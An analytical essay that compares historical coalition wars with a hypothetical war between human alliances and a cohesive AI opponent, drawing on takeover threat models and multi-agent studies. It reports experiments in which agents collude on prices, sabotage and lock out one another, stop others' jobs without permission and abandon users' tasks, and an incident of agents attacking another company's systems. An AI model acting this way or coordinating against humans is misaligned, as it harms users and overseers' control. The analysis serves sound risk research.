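The plan also shows how a coalition can coordinate without constant orders. Three monarchs traveled with Schwarzenberg's headquarters and often interfered, but each army's commander could decide whether to retreat or attack based on whether he was facing Napoleon, without waiting for the monarchs to agree.

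### The treaty of Chaumont

After their victory at Leipzig, the allies nearly split again. The Austrian foreign minister, Klemens von Metternich, wanted to offer Napoleon peace if France accepted smaller borders. In February 1814 Napoleon won several battles inside France within a week, and the Austrians pressed for an armistice.

Britain, Austria, Russia and Prussia answered with the Treaty of Chaumont, dated March 1 and printed in full in Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Each power would keep 150,000 men in the field, not counting garrisons. None would negotiate separately or make peace or a truce without the others' consent. Britain would pay the other three £5 million for 1814, more than twice its average yearly spending on subsidies in the previous decade. The four also promised to defend one another against France for 20 years, each sending 60,000 men to a member under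 attack.

Russia and Prussia had already promised a year earlier not to make a separate peace, and Russia broke a similar promise in 1918. Britain's money may have given the new promise more force. Britain paid in monthly installments, so a member that made its own peace would presumably have lost the rest. The long guarantee also mattered, because a government that expects help after the war has less reason to seek the enemy's goodwill during it.

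The treaty had little time to affect the war of 1814, because Paris surrendered on March 31. The following year was a better test. When Napoleon returned from exile, the four powers renewed their commitments within weeks. As in 1805, he tried to win before all his enemies could assemble, and on June 16 he beat the Prussians at Ligny. This time they retreated north rather than back along their supply line, so that they could stay within reach of the British-led army. Two days later they reached Waterloo in time to decide the battle.

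Schneid attributes the allied victory of 1813 and 1814 above all to unity of purpose, since the allies put off their territorial disputes until they had beaten Napoleon. But France was also weaker, and all four great powers were fighting it together for the first time. The effects of these three changes are hard to separate, because no coalition tried the methods of 1813 against the stronger France of 1805, and because France's losses caused much of the other two. Prussia and Austria had fought alongside Napoleon in 1812 and changed sides only after he lost his army.

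### Prussia in the Seven Years' War

Between 1756 and 1763 Austria, France, Russia, Sweden and most of the smaller German states fought Prussia, and Prussia kept all its territory. It had between four and five million people, while France alone had about 25 million. Prussia was united but weaker than each of its three main enemies, so its survival is better evidence about the effect of unity than about the effect of strength.

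Prussia's king, Frederick II, also commanded its army, and he used his central position much as Napoleon later did. In November 1757 he beat a French and German army at Rossbach, then marched across Saxony and beat the Austrians at Leuthen a month later. In August 1759 a combined Russian and Austrian army destroyed more than a third of his force at Kunersdorf, near Berlin, and almost captured him. The victors did not march on the capital. The Russians had lost heavily and thought it was the Austrians' turn to fight, while the Austrians cared more about recovering Saxony and Silesia.

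By the end of 1761 Prussia was close to defeat. Then the Russian empress Elizabeth died, and her successor, Peter III, who admired Frederick, made peace. Sweden did the same, and Austria could not win without them.

Prussia had help from Britain, which sent it £670,000 a year for four years and paid for an army in western Germany that kept the French busy. Its survival also depended on the death of Empress Elizabeth of Russia. If she had lived another year, historians might now cite the war as evidence that coalitions win. A coalition can lose a member when any of its rulers dies or is overthrown. A united state depends on fewer rulers, but losing one could do it more harm, a risk Prussia faced when Frederick was nearly captured.

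### Israel in 1948

Egypt, Transjordan, Syria, Iraq and Lebanon invaded the day after Israel declared independence in May 1948. Together they had more than 25 million people, compared with about 650,000 Jewish inhabitants in Israel. But historians usually put the invading armies at about 25,000 men and Israel's forces at about 35,000. The Arab armies had more heavy weapons at first. Israel caught up by importing arms from Czechoslovakia during a truce in June, and by December it had more than 90,000 soldiers.

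Israel was therefore stronger at the front than the coalition it faced, although the coalition's summed capability scores would be higher. The Arab governments committed little, partly because they distrusted each other. King Abdullah of Transjordan, who had secretly met Jewish representatives before the war, wanted the land west of the Jordan, and Egypt did not want him to have it. When Israel attacked the Egyptians in October, Transjordan's army, the best on the Arab side, did little to help them. Egypt signed an armistice in February 1949, and Lebanon, Transjordan and Syria followed one by one.

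Israel's government had to unite several armed groups into one army, and in June 1948 its soldiers fired on the *Altalena*, a ship carrying weapons for one of those groups.

Allies with separate commands can defeat a larger state. In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire on several fronts, each under its own officers, and drove it out of most of its European territory in a few months. The empire had just fought a war with Italy and could not concentrate its troops. The winners quarreled over the captured land, and in June 1913 Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece.

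### Whether a coalition forms at all

A coalition can beat a strong state only if enough governments join it. According to balance of power theory, they usually will, because states threatened by one dominant power build up their armies or combine against it, which political scientists call balancing.

In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight cases outside modern Europe, spanning more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency for states to restore a balance of power, and in several cases one power came to dominate. A related book, edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), includes chapters on Assyria, on Persia and the Greek city-states, and on the rise of Rome.

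Ancient China is the clearest example of such coalitions failing. The kingdom of Qin spent generations using bribes, threats and offers of land to break up alliances among its six main rivals, and it conquered all six between 230 and 221 BCE. Each conquest gave Qin more land and soldiers for the next.

Europe looks different, at least on land. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson 2007) found that great powers systematically balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers or equally dominant sea powers. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010) covered five centuries and found that when one sea power held a larger share of naval strength, coalitions against it became fewer and smaller, and more states allied with it. Levy and Thompson think this is because sea powers want access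 to markets more than they want their rivals' territory.

Whether states combine therefore seems to depend on what they fear the strong state will do with its strength. Five centuries also contain few land powers that came close to hegemony, usually listed as Spain under Philip II, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany in the two world wars. States that balance can still lose, as the first five coalitions against Revolutionary and Napoleonic France all did.

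### What can be inferred from so few cases

Two of the seven coalitions against France won. If these were seven independent trials, the true chance of success could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%, but the coalitions were not independent, since the same powers fought the same enemy each time and learned from their defeats. Adding the wars of Prussia, Israel and the Balkan states would not produce a usable win rate either, because historians remember these wars for their surprising results.

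The cases are more useful for showing how such wars unfold. In 1757 and 1805 the united side beat its enemies one at a time, before they could combine. In 1813 and 1815 the coalition prevented this by keeping its armies within reach of one another. Distance also helped protect Britain and Russia, which Napoleon never conquered, so there was always someone left to start the next coalition. He had to win every time, because one or two defeats would be enough to bring him down.

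Suppose a coalition has a 20% chance of success in each attempt and its members survive every defeat. The chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁷, or about 79%. The six kingdoms that faced Qin could not keep trying, because Qin eventually conquered each of them.

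## How cohesive an AI opponent would be

Napoleon and the kings of Qin could fight their enemies one at a time because each directed a single state. An AI opponent would have that advantage only if its many systems acted as one side. They would have to pursue the same result (cohesion of aims) and work well together (cohesion of skill).

Shared aims and good coordination don't always go together in human coalitions. Britain and France shared an aim in 1914 but coordinated badly at first, while France and Piedmont won together in 1859 with different aims.

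### Why AI systems might act as one

One well-known argument that AI could defeat humanity takes the AI's unity as a premise. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposes that humans build AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and leaves aside why the systems would do so. He imagines an AI that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer, and estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, before the copies earn money to rent more hardware.

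Karnofsky also answers the objection that no single AI system could prevail because many companies and governments will have AI. Karnofsky argues that if the AIs have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate, "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." Like a sum of capability scores, this count leaves out any strength lost when many members fight together.

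Copies of one model might lose less effectiveness when fighting together than human allies do. They start with the same dispositions from their shared training, and none has its own voters to satisfy or border to defend. States sign treaties because they doubt each other's intentions, whereas a copy could predict another copy fairly well by considering what it would do itself. Developers can also make more copies of a useful system whenever they like, which no government can do with a good general.

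Fast communication is a weaker reason to expect an AI opponent to be cohesive. Computers can send messages almost instantly, but the recipient still has to process them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that passing on what they know takes AI systems about as much work as acting on it. A large AI force might therefore tell its members only what they need to know, as human armies do.

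Developers also have commercial reasons to make AI systems cooperate. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that companies would stop writing detailed instructions for teams of AI agents and would instead train models to divide up work themselves. It cited a research tool in which several copies of Claude did 90% better than a single copy on Anthropic's own test, but used almost four times as much computing. Epoch AI's prediction covered only the next one or two years and systems from one provider, and it warned that agents from different companies might have competing interests.

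The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario would also have coalition partners. They would use payment, promises or threats to recruit people to rent property and servers for them, and those people could change sides or inform the authorities.

### How well teams of agents work

Researchers can test cohesion of skill with AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. Early results were poor. According to the review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), in 2025 Cemri and colleagues examined seven popular systems for running teams of agents and found that teams often did little better than single agents. They listed 14 ways in which teams failed, including conflicting assumptions and stopping too early.

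Newer teams do much better on some tasks. Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *The New Science of Managing Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 very hard mathematics problems. Agents working independently solved 35% of them, and a team of four solved 57%. An organization that worked in phases, with agents exploring alternatives and a team then checking each promising answer, solved 78%. The sample is small, and the phased organization solved only five more problems than the team of four.

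Far larger teams of AI agents can also finish a task. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) includes a version of the proof that a computer can check. The system behind the proof ran 10,000 agents for 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems* (2026), but the result does not show how many of them were needed.

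Teams also use more computing than single agents, which accounts for some of their success. *PACE* (2026) pools comparisons from many studies, and teams did better in only 24% of the 360 comparisons where the single agent could also make several attempts. In one of the pooled studies, teams did better when each agent could do very little reasoning, but single agents did better once they could do about five times as much.

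Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) found something similar when GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each built 50 web applications, both alone and as a lead agent with up to five helpers at a time. At medium effort, Sol scored 77.6% alone and 84.9% with a team. The other three differences were small enough to be due to chance. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and at maximum effort, Opus's teams took more than twice as long.

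These studies mostly ask whether a team is worth its cost. An opponent with abundant computing power could afford waste, and would care more about whether each additional agent still added something. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, sets a limit on this. If a share *p* of a job can be split among *s* workers and the rest must happen in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of at most:

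*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90% of a job can be split among agents, five agents can do it at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and even a million can do it no more than 10 times as fast. If only 20% can be split, those limits fall to about 1.2 and 1.25 times. An AI force could search for weaknesses in thousands of computer networks at once, but it would have to breach a network before attacking through it.

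### Who divides the work

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the formula on teams of one to five copies of the same model completing 20 linked programming tasks. When the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, the median team worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent. When the agents chose their own tasks, the median team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. Agents overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the earlier steps were ready. These teams failed a median of 19 software checks, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned tasks.

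This looks like Morey's argument for unified command, but the conditions of the comparison favored central direction. The researchers knew every task and how it depended on the others, and, unlike in a war, nothing changed during the work. The self-organized teams also lost less time to slow members, because a faster agent could pick up unfinished work.

Putting one agent in charge does not always help a group of AI agents. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Some groups had an agent as chief executive, others had set roles, and others organized themselves. The structure made little difference to the results, and all the games were bad.

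The model mattered much more. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each proposed around 900 changes to the shared code and completed few of them. The later Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but mainly because their agents kept to their own files, much as allied armies avoid quarrels by holding separate stretches of front. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared files and completed most of its changes.

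In another Anthropic test, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum searched 15 software projects for flaws and found 266. Separate agents, using about a quarter as much computing, found 21. Half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas the separate agents were told to search. Inside those areas, the two methods used a similar amount of computing per flaw. The team's advantage came largely from its freedom to choose where to search.

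Agents have more trouble combining what they know. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) split problems that one model could solve alone between pairs of models, and the pairs did worse than a single model with all the information. Anthropic ran a harder version with groups of four, in which the facts everyone knew pointed to the wrong choice and the facts each agent held privately pointed to the right one. Groups of most models chose correctly in 17% to 36% of 400 trials, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time.

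A failure rate measured on one generation of models can therefore be out of date within months. But models do not automatically get better at cooperating as they improve at other tasks. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), some models that were good at the basic tasks of a survival game still cooperated poorly, and the best of them scored 17.5% for coordination at the hardest level.

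### Agents that work for different people

In these tests every agent had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave each agent its own user and made the users share something scarce. They compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. For Claude Opus 5, the results as a percentage of the best possible outcome were:

| What the users shared | One coordinator | Separate agents | Separate agents with added instructions |
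|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | – |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 95% |

The agents in the table could send each other messages. Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget reached only 7%.

As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles free riding in a coalition, but the agents had no soldiers of their own to protect. Paliskara and colleagues think a more likely reason is that no agent took responsibility for deciding whose jobs came first. Adding a lead agent improved the results at every team size, and with four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs by value did better than the coordinator.

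On the software release, Opus 5 agents that knew the order of priority in advance did about as well without a lead as with one. The Trachenberg plan worked similarly, since each allied commander knew beforehand when to retreat and when to attack. But the added instructions gave the agents part of the answer, so the result shows that such teams can follow a good plan without showing that they can produce one.

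GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

### Whether AI systems would want the same result

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of interacting AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but fail to work together, come into conflict when their goals differ, and collude when they cooperate in ways that people do not want. Miscoordination would make an AI opponent less skilled and conflict would divide its aims, but AI systems without a common goal might still combine against people through collusion.

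Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage each other's work and lock each other out. Although they had the same training, their instructions gave them conflicting aims.

Most of these fights ended by force or never settled in runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. Different instructions can therefore divide identical systems, but the newest systems can settle their differences without outside help, and they may drop their instructions to do it. Many of the truces included a request for a human to step in, which a hostile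 AI would be unlikely to make.

Agents can also cooperate while their goals conflict. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, where they competed for the same customers, and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices by watching the public listings. Keeping prices up is much easier than fighting a war, though, because each seller can see at once whether the others are keeping to the deal.

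A group can also pursue an aim that some of its members reject. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with simulated companies on 12 tasks where the most profitable answer was unethical. The companies did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than the companies on a seven-point scale, and the gap was still 2.27 excluding the cases where an agent refused the work.

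When some agents in a simulated consulting firm refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. A reluctant NATO government could block a target or keep its troops at home, but the other agents could replace anything the refusing agents contributed. Shen and colleagues do not claim that every model behaves this way, and the models they tested are now several generations old.

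### When copies make the same choice

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that AI systems could turn on people together without sharing any lasting goal. Something in a shared environment, or other agents' example, could push many copies the same way at once. Anderson cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and some gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue. But those agents may have been misbehaving already, and the group wanted only the answers to a test.

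Copies often behave alike. In Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their code branch the same name. This likeness could help a conspiracy stay secret. Suppose 100 AI systems learn of a plot against humans and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that none of them reports it is about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰) if they decide independently, but 95% if they all decide alike. For real copies, the chance would be somewhere in between, because each would have seen different things before choosing.

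The similarity of AI copies is also a weakness, because if one copy makes an error, the others will probably make it too. When Anthropic let agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents in one run sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Lattimer and colleagues add that a team of copies has less independent judgment than a team of people. An enemy that found a way to deceive one copy could try it on the others.

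Future training could make AI systems either more or less united. Anderson expects that agents trained only to cooperate will defer too readily to a group. Agents rewarded for their own share of the work might free ride or claim credit for others' work, and agents trained by competing might learn to exploit one another.

Most of these experiments used copies of a single model, so they give little evidence about how rival companies' systems would treat each other. Those systems would differ in training and perhaps in aims, which could give humans a chance to bargain with some of them.

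Even so, AI systems with different aims might unite long enough to win. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a revolution, in which people who have mostly obeyed the government join forces when they see a real chance of success. The Balkan states joined forces in a similar way in 1912, and were fighting each other within a year. An AI side of this kind would be a coalition whose members would have to settle who got what afterward. Each would have a reason to hold back some of its strength for that contest, as Chiang Kai-shek did during the war with Japan.

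## What the war record implies for human alliances facing such an opponent

The human side would be a coalition too, and if most governments joined, it would be larger than any in the historical record. Some argue that its divisions might not matter much, because people will have their own aligned AI systems, meaning ones that do what their users want.

The main premise comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It holds that whatever strategy an unaligned AI might use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size can use an equivalent one and gain about as much. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in tic-tac-toe can't have a sure way to win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then copy it, since an extra mark never hurts a player. If the assumption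 holds, people who start with 90% of the world's resources and have aligned AI should keep about 90% of the influence. Christiano offered it as a premise for other arguments, and the post describes ways it could fail.

The assumption that humans can copy an AI's strategies is safest for strategies that need no partners. If an AI gains influence by investing in factories and research, each country can do the same and keep its share of a growing economy, whatever its neighbors do. But in war, an AI with one plan could mass its strength against one country, or give up ground in one place to win in another. A group of states can copy this only if some members accept losses for the sake of the rest.

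Free riding would also weaken the alliance. In the contest model, nine equal allies who hold 90% of the total strength and choose their efforts jointly win 90% of the time, as the strategy-stealing assumption implies. If each ally decides separately, they win only 75% of the time.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai also objected that people may fail to copy a strategy they don't understand, and that an AI that defers to its users will repeat their mistakes. Christiano replied that users could tell the AI to acquire influence for them to use later, and let it choose the method. That works better for one user than for thirty allied governments, which would have to agree on who holds the influence afterward.

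### Which findings would carry over

Each finding about past coalitions depends on conditions that researchers seldom had to state, because the wars they studied met them. The last column of this table is a judgment, since no one has fought a war against a united AI opponent.

| Finding from past wars | What it depends on | Would that hold against a cohesive AI opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| States with partners win more often | Partners' armies and industries add to the same fight | Partly, since land and factories would add up, but few countries have much advanced computing |
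| Partners hold back effort | Each government pays its own costs and shares the result | Probably |
| Coalitions with one commander do better | Members trust the commander, and orders reach their troops | Doubtful if the members include rivals such as the United States and China |
| Partners who have fought together win more battles | Lessons from earlier battles still apply | Only for old allies, and only for what they learned about one another |
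| A weak member can expose its partners | The enemy can reach the others through it | Probably, especially where members share networks |
| Members fighting apart leave more often | The enemy can offer one member a truce that it believes | Depends on whether anyone trusts the AI's promises |
| Members of losing coalitions leave more often | Leaving early brings better terms than fighting on | Not if defeat would be equally bad for everyone |

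Every case behind the table is a war among human states or armed movements. Both sides had soldiers who took years to raise and were hard to replace, and leaders who could be bribed, frightened or voted out. An AI opponent might share few of these traits, so the size of an effect in the war data is weak evidence of its size in a war against an AI.

The win rates of past coalitions can't be converted into odds for humanity, in part because those odds would depend heavily on how strong the AI was. In Lanchester's model of battle, two allies with 70 soldiers each beat any army of fewer than 140 if they attack together. If they attack one after the other, they lose to any army of more than about 99. Unity therefore changes the winner only if the enemy has between about 99 and 140 soldiers. Similarly, unity among humans wouldn't change the outcome against an AI that was much weaker or much stronger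 than they were.

### What would favor the human side

People run nearly all the world's farms, mines, power stations and factories, and an AI opponent would depend on many of them at first. If coalitions win by pooling strength, this gives a human alliance a large advantage. But governments often commit only part of what they have, as the Arab states did in 1948, and the AI side could grow faster than the human side by copying its systems.

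A threat to everyone should make allies try harder, and the contest model gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose *n* equal allies each value victory *v* times as much as their enemy does, because defeat would cost them everything. If they decide separately, the same steps as before give their chance of winning:

*p* = *n* / (*n* + √(*n*/*v*))

With nine allies and *v* = 4, the chance of winning rises from 75% to 86%. It would be about 95% if the allies chose their efforts jointly instead of free riding. But if the AI expected people to shut it down after a defeat, it might value victory as highly as the allies do, which would return *v* to 1 and their chance of winning to 75%.

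Shared danger could also give governments a reason to fight on a common front, and members of past coalitions who fought that way seldom left. Governments could imitate the mixed armies of 1813 by defending power grids, data centers and communications with staff from several countries, which would make it hard for any member to make a separate deal in secret. But a war against an AI might have no front. Each government would be removing hostile systems from its own networks under its own laws, which is more like past wars fought on separate fronts, where members left much more often.

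### Partners without a common past

The United States and China last fought on the same side in 1945, so a coalition that depended on both would start without the advantage of having recently fought together. Long-standing allies such as the United States and Britain would know one another but would still be unfamiliar with the enemy.

Coalitions can learn during a war, and they often integrate their commands as their losses mount. This helps only if they are still able to keep fighting after the first defeats. Napoleon's enemies were, but the states that fought Qin were not.

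The members of an alliance would also lack a commander they all trusted. Even Britain and France accepted Foch as overall commander only after the German army had nearly separated their forces. The United States and China would each be reluctant to put their forces under the other's general. They could accept an AI system as a neutral commander only if every member believed that it favored none of them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on commitments that could lower the risk of preventive war, lists ways for countries to verify claims about each other's AI systems among the unsolved technical problems.

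A coalition may not need a commander if its members agree on rules in advance, as the allies against Napoleon did at Trachenberg. Governments could decide in peacetime which data centers each would disconnect, and on what signal. Such a plan is weakest when the enemy does something nobody foresaw, and that is also when a committee of governments would be slowest to replace it.

### Whether humans and AI could strike a deal

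Most conflicts between states end without a war, because fighting destroys things that both sides want. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether this would also protect people from war with AI. Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human abilities, conflicting goals and enough power to compete with states. The argument does not cover AI that is vastly stronger than people, since such AI would have no reason to bargain with them.

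Goldstein uses the standard bargaining model of war. Suppose people have a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of everything at stake. By fighting, people can expect 48% of the original total (0.6 × 0.8) and the AI 32% (0.4 × 0.8). Both sides would therefore do better with any deal that gives people between 48% and 68%.

Deals can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. If people put their chance of winning at 80%, the AI puts people's chance at 40%, and war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, people will want at least 64% of the total and the AI at least 48%, which adds up to more than 100%. Goldstein expects such disagreements to be common because no war of this kind has taken place, test scores don't translate into military strength, and people may assume that a machine could never beat them.

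A coalition makes the problem worse, because its members can also disagree. Suppose one government thinks people have a 60% chance of winning and its partner thinks they have a 20% chance. If the AI offers to leave people 30% of what is at stake, the first government would rather fight, because it expects 48% from war, while the second would rather accept, because it expects only 16%. The AI could split these allies with an honest public offer.

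Deals can also fail when power is shifting, because the weaker side may not trust the other to keep its promises as it grows stronger. Suppose the two sides divide a prize of equal size every year for ten years, and a war in the first year would decide who gets all ten. Again people have a 60% chance of winning now, but it will fall to 20% after the first year. Fighting now is worth 4.8 prizes to them. If they wait, the AI will soon have no reason to offer more than the 16% a year they could then expect from war. Even if it gave them the whole prize in the first year, they would get only 1 + 9 × 0.16, or 2.44 prizes, over the ten years. Splitting the prize equally every year would give each side five prizes, which is better for both than war, but the AI can't prove that it would keep a promise to do so once it was stronger.

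This gives people a reason to strike early, but each government would also have a reason to leave the fighting to the others. Some disputes would be especially hard to settle because any compromise changes the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off switch.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes the same danger as a game with two stable outcomes, one where neither side attacks and one where both do. A coalition has more ways to move from the first to the second. If ten governments each have an independent 5% chance of attacking first in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

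### Limits on a war that has started

Even at war, the two sides might want to limit the damage. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which both sides get 0.4 if they hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies have often reached this level of confidence by relying on obvious limits that apply to both sides, such as a river or the difference between soldiers and civilians. An AI side might have no civilians, cities or territory that humans could spare in return. Its computers might also be inside human cities, where attacking them could kill many people. The allies hosting the computers would suffer those deaths, and their governments might refuse to allow the attack, much as some NATO governments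 blocked targets during the Kosovo war.

Goldstein proposes measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, trading with AI systems, and giving them a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect. Another proposal is to build AI systems so different from each other that they struggle to unite. In an example Goldstein takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, a man with only six bullets defeats a mob of twenty if the mob cannot coordinate. In a war against a cohesive AI opponent, human governments would be in the mob's position, and each would prefer that another attacked first.

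### Replies to the argument

The closest published debate concerns a companion paper, *AI Survival Stories*, which Goldstein wrote with Herman Cappelen and John Hawthorne. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries have had them for centuries. Svarc adds that an AI's desire for power does not show how much power it would seek or what it would sacrifice to get it.

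Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point but doubt that the comparison with countries holds. Peace between countries rests partly on deterrence, which requires each side to be able to hurt the other. People might not be able to deter a far stronger AI. Svarc's comparison is therefore most reassuring while the two sides are roughly equal, which is also when the war record is most useful.

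Mohseni (2026) builds on Goldstein in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* and questions whether peace would be good enough. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed, so a peaceful agreement could leave people worse off than they were before AI existed.

In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them only as much as their leverage is worth. They have leverage if the AI needs something from them or if they can damage it. Suppose technology has made resources four times as productive, so that people need 25% of them to live as well as before. If the AI could produce 90% as much without people as with them, their cooperation is worth only 10% of its output. To live as well as before, they would also need to be able to destroy more than 15% of that output. A fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller share of the output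 as the AI grows.

This result depends on the AI wanting ever more resources. Mohseni accepts that an AI that could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people might leave them alone.

### Private offers to single states

An AI opponent could also make separate deals. Mohseni shows the danger with an example of several identical groups of people who can each supply something the AI needs, such as electricity. If the AI can buy from any of them, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal, however badly the AI needs the electricity. People keep their leverage only if none of the groups sells separately.

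One defection could do far more harm against an AI than in an ordinary war. A coalition of ten equal states that loses one still has 90% of its strength, but ten suppliers withholding electricity lose all their leverage if one of them can meet the AI's whole demand. Real suppliers differ, though, and only a few places make the most advanced chips, so a small group of countries might hold out successfully. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, such a group stays better off than before AI until the AI hardly needs what it supplies, while everyone else falls behind much earlier.

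Christiano worries about a related failure of strategy stealing, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Suppose nine states and an unaligned AI each control 10% of the world's resources. If two states give theirs to the AI, it controls 30%, without having copied or outdone anyone's strategy.

Goldstein's own argument gives the best reason to think that coalition members fighting separately might abandon their partners less often than in past wars. If people cannot trust a rising AI to keep its promises, a government thinking of leaving cannot trust it either. A separate peace would last only until the AI no longer needed it, so the AI's offers would be worth less than those of past enemies.

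Governments have accepted such offers anyway. The Soviet Union made its pact with Germany in August 1939, and Germany invaded it less than two years later. An AI could also hand over money, medicines or weapons designs in advance, and a leader who expects to leave office soon may care little about what happens afterward.

Some people hope to solve the trust problem with technology that makes an AI keep its promises. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the same technology would make an AI's threats believable and so make extortion easier. Mohseni adds that people would get the best terms by building it early, while they can still halt the development of stronger AI.

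Halting AI development would itself require states to act together. Cappelen and colleagues point out that countries outside such a ban can expect much faster economic growth, which gives every member a strong reason to leave. The first defection from a human coalition might therefore happen for commercial reasons, years before any war.

### AI tools in allied headquarters

AI might also make it easier for human allies to fight together. Marco Criscuolo, a NATO official, discussed this prospect on a panel at a security conference in Sydney in December 2025. *Ukraine shows AI changing how coalitions fight*, an article about the panel in The Strategist, suggests that AI could become the "connective tissue" of multinational forces, which have always been slowed down by different procedures and national limits on how troops can be used.

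The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines data from many sources into one picture for commanders. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American army corps used it to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. But this saving came within one country's army, where nobody had to ask an ally for permission.

NATO's version became operational in 2026. According to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*, all 32 members have access to it, and everyone in the command that runs the alliance's operations can use it. Colonel Arnel David, who leads the project, said generals and admirals supported it but many middle-ranking officers preferred to keep using PowerPoint.

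*Coalition Operations* (2026), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, looks at four ways such software could help allies. It could give them a shared picture of the battlefield, support joint decisions about targets, speed up the release of secret information to partners and translate between languages. CSET notes that staff have tracked national caveats in "enormous spreadsheets", so software that shows at once which troops may do what would be a real improvement.

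CSET concludes that the main obstacles are political and bureaucratic, and Kosovo suggests why. Software can list every target that needs a government's approval, but the government still has to approve them. If staff work on a target takes one day and approval in the capitals takes 14, software that speeds up the staff work 100-fold shortens the process only from 15 days to just over 14. Tools like Maven help most when allies already agree but have trouble passing information to one another. They would have helped the American pilots near Basra who could not hear the British on their radios, but not the French and Piedmontese in 1859, who wanted different things.

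Governments can sometimes remove bureaucratic obstacles quickly. CSET reports that NATO's Maven passed its first security review in six months and received full approval within a year, while such approval can take 18 months on American networks. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026) describes experiments in which American, Canadian and British forces tested AI tools for directing battles jointly. These examples suggest that coordinating staff work is getting easier for close allies. They are not evidence about results in combat, and the three countries in the experiments are among the most experienced partners in the world.

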